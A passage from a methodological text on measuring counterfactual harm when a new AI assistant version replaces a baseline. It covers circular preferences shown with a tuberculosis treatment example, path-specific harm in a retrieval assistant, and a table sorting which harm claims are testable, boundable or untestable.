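In this setting, any harm that we can prove from the data therefore appears as a fall in some group's average. People still disagree about how much weight to give harm that is possible but unproven. Group averages have a practical advantage for release decisions because the company can later check whether it was right. A high upper limit on individual harm is still a useful warning, because it gives the company a reason to look for features that separate the users who gain from those who lose.

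With graded scores, minimising counterfactual harm can also produce circular preferences between options. *Counterfactual harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) ranks six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects) and compares three invented options.

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | outcome 1, for 1/6 of patients | outcome 4, for 5/6 |
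| Strong antibiotics | outcome 2, for 1/2 | outcome 5, for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | outcome 3, for 5/6 | outcome 6, for 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least 2/3 of patients worse off than no treatment would.

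The same could happen over successive software releases. Each version could improve at least as many episodes as it worsens relative to the previous one, yet the last version could do worse than the first on most episodes. Comparing average scores avoids the circle but requires deciding how much each outcome is worth. In the tuberculosis example, Sawant and Stensrud show that any ranking of the three options is possible, depending on the values chosen. With pass-or-fail outcomes and equal weight on gains and losses, the circle can't arise because the rule then compares success rates.

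### Harm along separate paths

An upgrade can affect an episode in several ways at once. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides harm into direct harm and indirect harm, which acts through an intermediate step. Its example is a drug that affects a patient's health both directly and through its toxicity. The drug does direct harm if it would leave the patient worse off even with toxicity held at its level under standard care, and indirect harm if the change in toxicity makes a patient who takes the drug worse off.

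The two kinds of harm can cancel out. The table adapts their example to an assistant that searches for documents before it answers.

| Users | Baseline | Candidate using the baseline's documents | Candidate using its own documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Second half | fails | succeeds | fails |

Comparing the first and last columns shows no regressions. But the new answer-writing method harms the first half of users, and the new search harms the second half. If the company later reverted only the search, the first half would start to fail.

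Even a randomised trial can't identify these shares, so Yan and colleagues derive limits on them and a method for estimating those limits from data. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the intermediate step and the outcome. Their formula suits continuous scores, but its upper limit can be too high when scores tie, as pass-or-fail results do. Kallus's version is better in that case.

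An evaluator can give the candidate the documents that the baseline found, whereas a doctor can't give a patient the new drug with the old drug's toxicity. The evaluator can therefore measure the success rate in the middle column directly. The share of users harmed along each path still depends on how the evaluator matches the runs.

### Which claims can be tested

The table assumes that the evaluator can collect as much data as needed. "Boundable" means that the data limit the answer to a range.

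| Claim | Status | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's average score is higher | Testable | An A/B test or repeated runs |
| The candidate's distribution of scores dominates | Testable | Enough runs of each version, paired or not |
| The candidate is less likely to pass this item | Testable | Repeated runs of the item with both versions |
| Business accounts do worse on average | Testable | Random assignment within that group |
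| A certain share of users is worse off | Boundable | Success rates for each group; exact only if one version always succeeds or always fails in each group |
| No user is worse off | Boundable | A fall in any group's average disproves it; proving it requires an upper limit of zero |
| The baseline would have avoided yesterday's failure | Boundable | Both versions' success rates in similar episodes |
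| The candidate fails on 12% of the seeds where the baseline succeeds | Testable only under a stated coupling | Paired runs with a named sampler and a fixed rule for sharing draws |
| The upgrade caused this simulated refund to fail | Testable only under a stated coupling | A simulator whose designer has specified which events share random numbers |
| The new search harmed a certain share of simulated users | Testable only under a stated coupling | Candidate runs with each version's documents, matched by a stated rule |
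| This particular business user, for whom the candidate failed, would have succeeded with the baseline | Untestable | No design can show it unless new features reveal how that user would have fared |
| One of two simulators with the same success rates matches luck correctly | Untestable | No outcome data can show it unless someone can measure the source of the luck |
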